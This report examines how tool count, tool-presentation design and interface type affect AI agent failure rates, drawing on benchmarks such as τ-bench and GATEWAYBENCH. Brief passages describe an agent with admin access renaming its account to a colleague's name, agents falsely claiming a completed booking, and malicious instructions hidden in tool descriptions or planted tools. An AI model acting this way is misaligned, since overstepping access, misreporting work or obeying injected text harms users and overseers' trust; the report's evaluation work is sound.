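# Tool Count, Environment Complexity and Interface Type as Risk Factors for AI Agents

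## Agents, environments and how failure is measured

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents answer support requests, write software, edit documents and operate websites. Agents built on the same model can work under very different conditions. An agent may have five tools and a single database, or several hundred tools spread over email, a calendar and a payment service. It may send structured requests to other programs, or look at a screen and click. Conditions like these can change how often an agent fails and how much damage a failure does, and most of them can be identified before the agent starts work.

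### The agent loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on cases such as an airline customer who wants to change a flight. The customer types a message, and the model, which has the airline's rules in its prompt, requests the reservation record. The record shows a basic economy ticket, which the rules do not let anyone change, so the model explains this and offers to cancel the booking and make a new one. If the customer agrees, the model requests the cancellation, reads the result, requests the new booking, reads that result, and reports back.

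In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) write this loop as a(t+1) ~ π(· | g, τ(t)). The agent draws its next action a(t+1) from a probability distribution π that depends on the goal g and on τ(t), the whole record of the run so far. Two attempts at the same task can go differently because the agent draws its actions at random. An early mistake stays in the record, so it can affect everything after it.

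The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the prompt, runs the tool calls and manages the context, which is the text the model can see at a given moment. A tool definition describes a tool to the model and consists of a name, a description and a list of parameters. For an airline's agent, one definition might have the name "cancel_reservation", a sentence on what the tool does, and one parameter, the reservation number.

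Many harnesses get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and outside services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. According to the specification's page on tools (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a harness requests a list of tool definitions from a server, then sends calls that name a tool and fill in its parameters. If a call fails for a reason the model could fix, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an error message, which the harness should pass to the model so that it can try again.

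The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. A server that keeps a shopping basket, for instance, returns a basket number, which the model has to repeat in every later call. The maintainers found that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the number and carry it between tools. However, repeating the number is one more step where the model can make a mistake.

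State is the stored facts in a system that actions read and change, such as reservations, seat counts and account settings. An agent can access state through three types of interface, all of which can make the same change to the same record. An API (application programming interface) lets one program make structured requests to another. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the service behind an API can authenticate the caller, check the arguments and log the request. A GUI (graphical user interface) agent reads screenshots and acts with a mouse and keyboard, so it would cancel a flight by finding and clicking the right button on the airline's page. A CLI (command-line interface) agent types text commands into a terminal.

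### Risk before any check

A risk factor is a feature of the task or environment, knowable before the run, that raises the probability or severity of failure. The number of available tools can be a risk factor, but the number of calls the agent makes cannot, because it isn't known in advance and is partly a result of failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty.

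A condition can make an agent's failures more serious without making them more likely. The same paper describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. The administrator login probably did not make the question any harder to ask, but it gave a confused agent access to the user directory, and anyone setting up the task could have foreseen that.

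Auditors call this kind of risk inherent risk. PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the American standard on audit risk, defines it as the susceptibility of a statement in the accounts to material misstatement "before consideration of any related controls", and calls for stronger audit evidence where the risk of misstatement is higher. For an agent, inherent risk is the risk of error in a piece of work before counting any check on it, such as a manager's approval.

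### Success rate, unintended changes and pass^k

The success rate is the share of attempts that meet every condition of the task. Those conditions need to be about the state of the environment, because an agent can misreport what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, although the database may contain no reservation.

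Yao and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the final database is identical to the goal state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. An agent therefore fails if it leaves an unintended change in the final database, meaning one the task did not call for, even if it also makes the right change. But an agent can still pass after breaking the shop's policy, for example by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. In a plain success rate, an agent that gives up and one that cancels the wrong person's flight both score zero, so measuring harm requires counting unintended changes separately.

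An average can also hide inconsistency. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, it may succeed every time on three quarters of the tasks, or three times in four on each of them. The measure pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, tells these cases apart: it is the probability that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. For one task with c successes in n runs, the estimator is

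pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and k is 4. There are C(8,4) = 70 ways to pick four runs, and C(6,4) = 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21.

Computing (6/8)^4 instead gives 0.32, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why this method gives estimates that are too high on average. It is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count several times even though repeating it adds no new evidence.

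Pass^k should also be estimated for each task before averaging over tasks, because the order changes the result. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, for a mean of 0.35. Raising that mean to the fourth power gives 0.015. Raising each task's probability to the fourth power and then averaging gives 0.10, nearly seven times as much, because almost all the consistent success comes from the easier quarter.

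Running each task many times does not make up for having few tasks. In a simulation by the same authors with 20 tasks run 20 times each, the correct standard error on the mean success rate was 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as independent tasks gave 0.025, which would make chance differences between benchmark scores look real.

### How small errors compound

If a task needs N calls, each call independently succeeds with probability p, and errors are not repaired, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% reliability per call, the task's success rate is 90% for 10 calls and 55% for 60, and it falls below 50% at 69 calls. For a 60-call task to succeed 90% of the time, each call would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

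This arithmetic is why people worry about anything that adds calls to a task, but it is a poor forecast for a real agent because neither assumption holds.

Duan and colleagues examined 1,403 errors in records of agents using desktop software and websites, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Both models are now old, so the change between them matters more than the exact rates.

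Among runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Partial recovery therefore did no better than none. The higher completion rate with full recovery may partly reflect task difficulty, since harder tasks produce both errors that are hard to recover from and failed runs.

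Wang and colleagues show how much recovery can matter using a simple model with probabilities chosen for illustration. A run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With these rates fixed, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about six in ten if they recover with probability 0.25 per step.

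Independence also fails, in more than one way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a long, simple task and supplied the plan and the knowledge it required. When they planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell. Showing one of the models fewer of its past turns helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared in the same experiments when a model reasoned at length before answering, so it may be weak in current agents, most of which reason this way.

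Errors can also spread through state, and better reasoning over the record does not prevent this. A wrong reservation number saved in a file is still wrong when the agent reads it forty calls later. Wang and colleagues cite repeated runs of Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, in which a call that strayed from the expected path was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point increase in the chance that the next call would also stray, with model and task held constant.

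Dependence between errors can make task success higher or lower than p^N. Suppose an agent never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of calls on the other half. Its average reliability per call is 99%, but it completes 65% of 60-call tasks, compared with 55% under the formula, because the errors are concentrated in the same runs.

A good fit to the formula does not prove that compounding is the cause. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of using language models to answer questions about program code. With one mid-sized model, the agent with tools got 25.0% of results right, compared with 58.3% for another approach. The paper suggests compounding as an explanation but notes that the experiment did not isolate it. Runs averaged 4.8 steps, so a per-step accuracy of about 75% would produce the 25% score. But we could match almost any score by choosing a per-step accuracy to fit it, so the match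 is weak evidence.

### Association and matched comparison

The same problem affects most benchmark scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, reports that failure rates generally rose with the size and diversity of the tool set as benchmarks grew from 73 tools to thousands of real services. This is only an association, because a benchmark with thousands of services is likely to differ from a small one in other ways that could lower the score, such as how its requests are worded, how well its tools are defined, how long its tasks are and how strictly they are scored.

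Sometimes an agent fails because the test is flawed. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails all of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. It also describes a flight-booking problem that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Zhu and Cai argue that a result, even from a sound test, describes the model, harness, environment and user together, because redesigning the commands available to a model can change what it achieves.

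Differences between tasks can easily be mistaken for the effect of something else. Wang and colleagues give the example of methods that try to predict from the early steps of a run whether it will fail. Such methods can look accurate on data pooled across tasks, but nearly all the comparisons behind one such result were between runs of different tasks. Early prediction was close to chance between runs of the same task, because the methods had mostly learned which tasks were hard.

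A matched comparison isolates the effect of one feature by varying it while holding the task, starting state, scoring, model and rest of the harness fixed. To test tool count, an experimenter could run the same airline requests against the same database with either ten or two hundred tools available. Each request needs several runs under both conditions, because a single difference could be due to chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) takes this approach to GUI agents, using paired statistical tests on repeated runs to identify individual tasks on which an agent became more or less consistent.

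Matching also makes small effects easier to detect. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on the same 104 booking tasks. The success rate rose from 0.534 to 0.627, with standard errors of 0.033 and 0.035. If the two scores had come from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the 0.093 difference would have been about 0.048, and chance could plausibly explain it. Comparing the scores task by task gave a standard error of 0.011, which leaves little doubt about the improvement. It also showed that the trained model did worse on 24 tasks, which can't be seen from the two averages alone.

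A result from a matched comparison still applies first to the agent tested. Milletarì and Kundu stress that a task's success probability depends on the agent attempting it, so two hundred tools may hurt one model badly and another hardly at all. Changing one feature can also change others. Two hundred tool definitions take up far more of the context than ten, so the comparison measures the combined effect of tool count and context length unless the experimenter adds a third condition, such as ten tools plus enough irrelevant text to match the length.

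## How many tools the agent is shown

The simplest way to give an agent tools is flat listing, in which the harness puts every available tool definition in the model's context from the start. If an airline's agent has ten tools and the airline connects it to a calendar service with thirty more, the context contains forty definitions on every turn, even when the customer only wants to change seats.

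### What one more definition does

Under flat listing, every tool definition takes up context. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, definitions go into the system message, where they count against the model's context limit and are billed as input. Both the limit and the bill are based on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A 500-token definition that is sent again on each turn adds 10,000 input tokens to a 20-turn task, whether or not the agent calls the tool. Caching the repeated text can lower the price, but the definition still takes up the same amount of context.

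The number of tools is only a rough guide to how much context they use, because definitions vary greatly in length. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives an example in which five common services have 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens. GitHub's 35 tools average roughly 740 tokens each, and Slack's 11 tools average roughly 1,900. Anthropic's *Tool search* gives a lower estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools, or 200 to 400 each.

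An extra definition also gives the model one more wrong tool to choose. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in parameters incorrectly, especially when tools have similar names. An extra tool that can change state can make failures more serious as well as more frequent. If the airline's agent calls a weather tool by mistake, it loses a turn, but if it calls a tool that sends calendar invitations, it may contact people who have nothing to do with the request.

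Finally, whoever runs an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools, and *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, notes that standard MCP passes them to the model unverified. A careless author can describe a tool misleadingly, and a malicious one can hide instructions in the description. The text can also change after someone has checked it. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports that 226 of the 1,470 servers inspected in 2025 declared that they could change their list of tools while running.

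### Tools installed, tools shown and tools needed

"The agent has 200 tools" can refer to the tools installed (all those the connected servers offer), the tools shown (those whose definitions are in the model's context) or the tools needed (those the task requires). An agent might have 200 tools installed, be shown 12 of them and need 3.

The number of tools installed depends largely on a few big servers. Most of the servers in Microsoft's survey had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. Connecting one of these can multiply an agent's tool count even if its work stays the same. Cursor's *Dynamic context discovery* (January 2026) reports that most MCP tools in the prompt go unused.

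An agent may be shown fewer tools than the user has installed. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to send the agent only the first 40 tools. In *Tools limited to 40 total*, a thread on the company's forum, a user describes an agent that could not see some of its Slack tools until the user switched off the GitHub server. The user had received no warning about the limit. Without those Slack tools, an agent would fail any task that depended on them, however good its model was. Leaving out a needed tool usually does far more harm than including a distractor tool, which is available but not needed for the task.

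On-demand discovery deliberately shows the model fewer tools than it can use. The harness gives the model a few search tools for finding and loading the others. In the version that Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes, the developer sends every definition to Anthropic's servers but marks most of them as deferred. The model starts with the search tool and perhaps three to five tools that it uses often. To open an issue on GitHub, it might search for "github", and the server adds the full definitions of the matching tools, up to five by default, to the context. The model can then call those tools for the rest of the conversation without searching again. One request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools.

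Other companies hide less from the model. With OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model still sees the name and description of a function that the developer defers individually, so deferring it mostly saves the tokens in its parameter list. If the developer groups functions together, the model sees only the group's name and description until it searches. According to a reply in the forum thread *What do your attached MCP servers actually cost you in tokens*, Cursor now gives its agent a compact catalogue of servers and tool names. Two agents with the same 500 tools installed and "tool search" switched on can therefore start with quite different contexts.

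The number of tools installed and the number shown at the start can both be known before a run. Under on-demand discovery, the number shown later depends on what the agent searches for, so it is partly a result of the run. The number needed has to be estimated from the task.

### Adding up to 1,500 irrelevant tools

*GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) varies the number of tools while keeping the tasks fixed. It compares seven MCP gateways, which are programs that give an agent access to all the tools on many MCP servers through one connection. Four of the gateways (AgentCore, Agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar) use flat listing, and the other three (Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost) use on-demand discovery.

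The main experiment used 150 ordinary tasks, 50 each in customer relationship management, finance and travel. Automatic checks of the environment's final state determined whether the agent had succeeded. For each task, the researchers added 0, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 irrelevant tools to the task's own tools. The added tools came from a pool of 11,118 real tools on 251 servers and kept their real names, descriptions and parameters, but a dummy server returned an error whenever the agent called one.

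They ran every combination with three agents: GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in a harness built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, and GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents. The table shows each design's mean success rate across its gateways.

| Agent | How the gateway presents tools | 0 added | 500 added | 1,000 added | 1,500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | Flat listing | 75.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
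| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | On-demand discovery | 47.5% | 41.1% | 42.9% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | Flat listing | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | On-demand discovery | 85.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Flat listing | 86.7% | 88.4% | 82.9% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | On-demand discovery | 71.8% | 68.2% | 70.5% | 68.0% |

Under flat listing, 500 irrelevant tools made almost no difference to any of the three agents. With 1,500, success fell by 10.0 points for GPT-5.1, 3.9 for GPT-5.4 and 6.0 for GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw.

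On-demand discovery completely protected GPT-5.4 from irrelevant tools, but GPT-5.1 did badly with it even when none had been added. It scored 47.5%, compared with 65.3% under flat listing with 1,500 extra tools in its context. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often skipped the search and called tools with made-up names and parameters. This problem was worst with Enkrypt, where the agent has to work through several layers of discovery. GPT-5.1 completed 23.3% of the tasks there, while GPT-5.4 completed 86.7%. Bifrost requires the model to write a short program for each call, and GPT-5.1 often put line breaks in the wrong places, so the program would not run.

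The harness also mattered. With no added tools, moving GPT-5.1 from the Agents SDK to OpenClaw raised its mean success rate by 11 points under flat listing and 24 points under on-demand discovery. Both gains are larger than the effect of adding 1,500 irrelevant tools, so a tool count is hard to interpret without knowing the model and harness.

AgentCore offers a search tool in addition to its full list of tools, but the agents almost never used it. GPT-5.4 used it in 19 of 1,800 runs. A search tool can reduce clutter only if the harness also keeps the other tool definitions out of the context.

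### Cost and time

The effect on token use was much larger than the effect on success. With GPT-5.4, flat listing used an average of 8,300 tokens per turn with no added tools and 233,300 with 1,500, or about 150 tokens per added tool. On-demand discovery used 9,100 and 12,600 tokens, respectively. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI charges double for GPT-5.4 input beyond 272,000 tokens. Flat listing with 1,500 short definitions comes close to that threshold and leaves less room for the task's documents and records.

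On-demand discovery was slower when there were few added tools, because searching takes extra turns. With no added tools, GPT-5.4 took an average of 30.1 seconds per task, compared with 20.8 under flat listing. Flat listing became slower somewhere between 500 and 1,000 added tools, and at 1,500 it took 64.1 seconds, compared with 38.7 for on-demand discovery. An operator with a capable model would therefore notice higher costs and longer delays well before any drop in success.

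In *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026), OpenAI reports running 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark with 36 servers connected, once with every tool in the context and once with tool search. Tool search cut total token use by 47%, and accuracy was the same. Cursor found a similar saving of 46.9% in runs that called an MCP tool, although the saving varied widely with the number of servers installed.

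### How firm the result is

Each gateway's success rate in Zheng and colleagues' experiment comes from a single run of the 150 tasks, so rates between 75% and 90% have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Lunar's success rate with GPT-5.4 was 89.3%, 84.0%, 89.3% and 78.0% as the number of added tools rose. The drop to 84.0% is probably noise, since the rate returned to 89.3% with another 500 tools.

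The means are steadier because each flat-listing mean pools 600 runs. If those runs were independent, the standard error on the change from 0 to 1,500 tools would be about 2.6 points for GPT-5.1 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4. Chance would then be unlikely to explain GPT-5.1's 10-point fall but could explain GPT-5.4's 3.9-point fall. This is only a rough guide because all four gateways ran the same tasks, so the runs are not fully independent. Lunar accounts for about three quarters of GPT-5.4's decline, and without it the mean falls by only 1.3 points.

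The flat gateways differed from one another more than a simple effect of tool count would predict. With GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK, LiteLLM lost 18.0 points and Agentgateway lost 1.3, although both put every tool in the context. Agentgateway ended within 1.5 points of its starting score with all three agents, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as comparatively robust. Tool order might partly explain the difference, because LiteLLM and Lunar sort their lists by server name, but the experiment did not test this.

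The study also had no condition with filler text of the same length, so the damage may have come from the roughly 225,000 tokens that the 1,500 tool definitions added rather than from the number of tools.

The most important limitation is that the experiment measures the effect of adding irrelevant tools but not the effect of confusion between similar ones, which is likely to be more common in a real company with several overlapping systems. To choose the irrelevant tools, the researchers used a language model to compare every server with the task's domain and removed any that overlapped. This was reasonable, because an agent might sensibly call a second flight-search tool and fail only because that tool was a dummy. But it meant that an agent booking travel never had to choose between two ways of booking a flight.

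A smaller experiment in the same paper used live services for managing code repositories, operating a browser and finding places on a map. Agentgateway, with GPT-5.1, succeeded on 52.3% of the tasks when there were 158 irrelevant tools and 54.0% when there were 358. This fits the main result, in which flat listing showed no loss at 500 tools. But the experiment covers only one flat gateway and has no condition without irrelevant tools.

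The benchmark also included tasks in which an attacker had planted a malicious tool. These attacks succeeded less often under on-demand discovery with all three agents, because the malicious text had fewer chances to enter the context. Part of GPT-5.1's apparent resistance came from its difficulty completing any task. Even with GPT-5.4, attack success varied about as much among the three discovery gateways as between the two designs, so on-demand discovery does not guarantee protection. This design made no clear difference to GPT-5.4 when the attack was in the data a tool returned, since a gateway does not control that data.

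### Earlier and steeper results

Experiments from 2025 found much larger effects, and people still cite them as if they described current agents. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, IBM Research, May 2025) tested models on 858 requests, each with a list of tools that grew from 49 to 741 on average. Performance fell by 7% to 85% as the list grew, and Microsoft repeated the upper figure in a warning about large tool sets.

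The range reflects big differences between models. On the simplest set of requests, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94% at its best and 76% at its worst, while Llama 3.1 70B's went from 93% to 22%. Mistral Large, which the 7-to-85% range leaves out, went from 94% to zero. With the longest lists, its answers became wordy and included made-up function names. GPT-4o was the strongest of these models, and its losses were among the smallest.

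These best and worst scores also reflect the position of the correct tool, which Kate and colleagues varied along with the number of tools. With the longest list, ToolACE-8B, a small model trained for tool use, scored from 28% to 71% on the same requests, depending on where the correct tool was in the list. Some of the decline that people attribute to tool count is therefore due to tool order.

The test was also stricter than most real work because the model had to make its call or calls in a single response, which was scored against the expected answer. An agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist normally gets an error message and can try again, so it may lose only a turn. This difference, the age of the models and the small size of several of them probably explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. Kate and colleagues also picked their distractors at random, without Zheng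 and colleagues' filter, so a few may have resembled the correct tool.

In *RAG-MCP* (May 2025), Gan and Sun asked a model to choose the right MCP server for web-search tasks. The model chose correctly 13.62% of the time when it saw the descriptions of all the candidates, and 43.13% of the time when a separate search step picked the most relevant candidate and showed the model only that one.

This is weak evidence about large tool sets. Gan and Sun tested one model, qwen-max-0125, on one kind of task. They describe 20 trials per method, but their percentages aren't multiples of 5%, as 20 trials would produce, so it is unclear how many runs they averaged. The prompt with all the candidates averaged only 2,134 tokens. At the 150 tokens per tool of the 2026 experiment, that is enough for about 14 tools, so an overloaded context can't explain the low score. The retrieval result was also poor.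 The model saw only one candidate, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the search step picking the wrong server.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the benefit of on-demand discovery shrank as models improved. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that tool search raised Claude Opus 4's score on an internal test with a large set of tools from 49% to 74%, a gain of 25 points. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 gained 8.6 points, rising from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic did not give the number of tools or tasks. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 a few months later found no gain in accuracy. The three results come from different tests or models, so they do not form a precise trend, but they agree with the small effects in Zheng and colleagues' data. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy may suffer even less from extra tools.

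### Fixed limits on the number of tools

Developers often limit the number of tools, but the recommended limits vary. OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, though it calls this "just a soft suggestion". Anthropic warns that the model's ability to pick the right tool declines beyond 30 to 50 tools, and recommends tool search once there are 10 tools or their definitions reach 10,000 tokens. Cursor's limit was 40 tools, which it defended in the forum thread *Increase the MCP tool* by saying that the model would struggle to choose from a longer list.

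These numbers are far too low as limits on unrelated tools for a capable model. When Zheng and colleagues added 500 tools in a flat list, mean success did not fall by even half a point for any of the three agents. They tested nothing between 0 and 500 added tools, so they can't show exactly where a decline begins, but a sharp, lasting drop at 20 or 40 irrelevant tools would still have been visible at 500.

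The low limits make more sense for tools that resemble one another, a case the experiment did not test. Ten tools that all search for customer records may cause more wrong choices than 500 that have nothing to do with customers. Counting tools does not measure this similarity, so a team that keeps to 20 may still have a confusing set.

To limit how much context tools use, a cap on tokens is better than a cap on the number of tools. The 11 Slack tools in Anthropic's example take up as much context as about 140 of the tools in the 2026 experiment. They would exceed Anthropic's threshold of 10,000 tokens but not a limit of 20 tools.

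A hard cap can also cause failures, as it did for the Cursor user whose Slack tools disappeared. Cursor has since moved to on-demand discovery, and a user in *Regarding the quantity limit of MCP tools* reports running more than 80 tools without a warning. On-demand discovery removes the arbitrary cut-off, but the agent has to find the tools it needs, and GPT-5.1's results show that a model can be much worse at this than at reading a long list.

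Along with its suggested limit, OpenAI advises testing an agent with different numbers of functions. For the airline's agent, a matched comparison would have three conditions: only the ten airline tools in the context, all forty tools in the context, and the ten airline tools in the context with the thirty calendar tools available through search. If the agent succeeds equally often in all three, the airline can choose based on cost and speed.

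## Finding and choosing the right tool

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to move a flight and put the new time in a calendar, and the harness has deferred the calendar tools. The agent has to search for a calendar tool, pick the right one from the results, fill in its parameters, and copy the new departure time from the booking system. Each step has its own typical error. The search can miss the tool, or the agent can pick one that sets a reminder instead of creating an event, enter the time in the wrong format, or copy the old departure time.

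### Searching

A tool search compares the agent's query with the text of the tool definitions, so a tool with a poor description is hard to find. In Anthropic's example, the description of "search_customer_orders" lists what the tool can search by and what it returns, while "query_db_orders" is described only as "Execute order query". A keyword search for "customer" would find the first and could easily miss the second. According to Anthropic's documentation, a search that matches nothing returns an empty list, not an error. An agent might then wrongly conclude that it has no suitable tool.

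Tool search can also fail because of the query. *SING* (2026), which proposes a different search method, notes that real requests are hard to compress into one query because they are often ambiguous, incomplete or spread over several turns.

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the wording of a request affects the search for tools. The benchmark has 1,228 tools, and many of its tasks come in a direct and an indirect version. The direct version might ask for hotels sorted by review score, and the indirect one for hotels "with good record". When a search component picked 20 tools from the task's field, it found 91% to 95% of the needed tools for direct requests but only about 58% for indirect ones.

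The search missed 42% of the needed tools, and most tasks needed between three and ten. If it found each tool independently with probability 0.58, it would find every needed tool for only 20% of three-tool tasks and 7% of five-tool tasks. Claude 4 called exactly the right set of tools on 44.5% of indirect requests when it was given every tool in the field, and on about 3% when it was given only the 20 the search picked.

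Most of this damage came from searching only once. When He and colleagues ran Claude 4 in an agent loop, it called the right set of tools on 3.1% of indirect requests with one search at the start, and on 47.2% with a new search before every step. An agent that has already looked up the hotel has more information about what to search for next. On-demand discovery, in which the agent writes its own queries as it works, is closer to searching before every step.

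In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its tool search raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 and 8.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Tool search removed 49% of Opus 4's failures and 42% of Opus 4.5's, so much of the difference between the two gains arose because the newer model had fewer failures to remove. Anthropic's current documentation covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 but gives no newer accuracy figures.

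### How long the list should be

A longer list of search results is likelier to contain the right tool, but it is also harder to choose from. The chance of ending up with the right tool is

P(right tool chosen) = P(right tool on the list) × P(agent chooses it, given that it is on the list)

and lengthening the list raises the first factor while lowering the second.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured both factors on 120 requests and a pool of 370 functions. A keyword search ranked the functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose exactly one from the top of the ranking. They tested fixed-length lists and adaptive lists, which a small trained program cut off based on the match scores.

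| List | Right function on the list | Claude chose it when listed | Right function chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive (2.2 on average) | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Five functions | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Overall, the fixed list of five did slightly better than the adaptive lists, by the equivalent of two requests in 120. The adaptive lists did better if we count only the requests where the right function was on the list (93.1% against 87.1%).

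The same thing happens on the medium-difficulty requests, where the search ranked the right function between second and fifth. Again counting only lists that contained the right function, Claude chose correctly 76.8% of the time with adaptive lists and 60.9% with lists of five. But the adaptive lists contained it for only 62.3% of these requests, so their overall rate was about 48%. The lists of five always contained it, so their rate stayed at 60.9%. There were only 23 medium-difficulty requests. The 76.8% also leaves out requests where the adaptive list ended before reaching the right function, and those may have been harder, so list length may not explain the whole 16-point gap.

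Some of Claude's errors may not have mattered in practice, because the pool contained similarly named functions such as "calc_area_triangle", "calculate_triangle_area" and "calculate_area", and only one function counted as correct for each request. The test also ended after one choice, whereas a real agent that finds nothing suitable on a short list can search again. This makes short lists less risky than they appear in the table. A wrong choice from a long list may be harder to undo if the tool changes state.

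Improving the search can help more than changing the length of the list. When Repantis and colleagues replaced keyword matching with a method that compares meanings, a list of five contained the right function 97.5% of the time. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar 97.1% for lists of three on a different set of tools. But a length that works for one catalogue may fail on another. On ToolBench, a benchmark with messier descriptions, meaning-based search put the right tool in the top five only 64.7% of the time, from just 50 candidates.

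These hit rates are hard to compare, because a search can reach a high one just by returning a long list. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this with a measure called bits-over-random:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is how often the search returns a list containing a right tool, and P_rand is how often a random list of the same length would contain one. If one tool out of N is right and the list has K tools, P_rand is K/N. Each extra bit means the ratio of P_obs to P_rand doubles.

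Suppose the airline has 40 tools, one of which is right. One search returns 5 tools and includes the right one 90% of the time. A random list of 5 would include it 12.5% of the time, so the search does 7.2 times better than chance and scores 2.8 bits. Another search returns 20 tools and includes the right one 95% of the time. A random list of 20 would include it 50% of the time, so this search scores only 0.9 bits despite its higher hit rate. If four of the 40 tools would work, a random list of 20 would contain at least one of them 95% of the time, and even a perfect search would score less than 0.1 bits.

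The measure works well for identifying padded lists but is a poor guide to the best length, because it gives short lists higher scores even when longer ones work better. In the experiment with Claude, the list of one function scored 7.9 bits and the list of five scored 6.0, although the list of five led to the right function 8 percentage points more often.

### Tools that resemble one another

Microsoft uses "tool-space interference" to describe tools that are reasonable on their own but make an agent less effective when available together. Its 2025 survey of MCP servers found 775 tools with colliding names. The most common name was "search", which 32 servers used.

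Identical tool names usually cause an obvious failure. Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference* that model providers' APIs reject a request that contains two tools with the same name. Some harnesses avoid this by adding the server's name to the tool's. This makes the names unique but doesn't help the agent choose between "brave_web_search", "tavily_web_search" and "google_search". The choice hardly matters if all three return similar results, but it matters a great deal if a company has two customer databases with similar search tools and only one database is up to date.

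The survey counted overlaps but did not measure how often they mislead an agent. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested what decides the choice between near-identical tools. Among 367,174 MCP tools, they found 169 named "send_email", with 78 different sets of parameters. They then had five models choose from lists of two to five tools that differed in one respect, such as the description or the parameters, and balanced the order of the tools.

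Parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. When two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was named "to" or "recipient_id", the models chose the "recipient_id" tool 1% to 10% of the time. When that field was named "receiver" instead, they chose the tool 35% to 51% of the time. The models probably avoided "recipient_id" because it suggests an internal identifier, while the request gave an email address. They also generally preferred tools with separate fields to ones that packed the same information into a single object. When only the tools' names differed, the models often chose whichever tool was listed first.

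Every tool in these comparisons could do the job, so the results show preferences rather than errors. When a request included a CC recipient that only one tool could accept, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. The models ran with extended reasoning off or at a minimum, and an agent that reasons before choosing may depend less on order. Still, a company whose old and new systems both offer "send_email" can't assume the agent will choose the new one, and changing a field name or the order of the list may change which system the agent uses.

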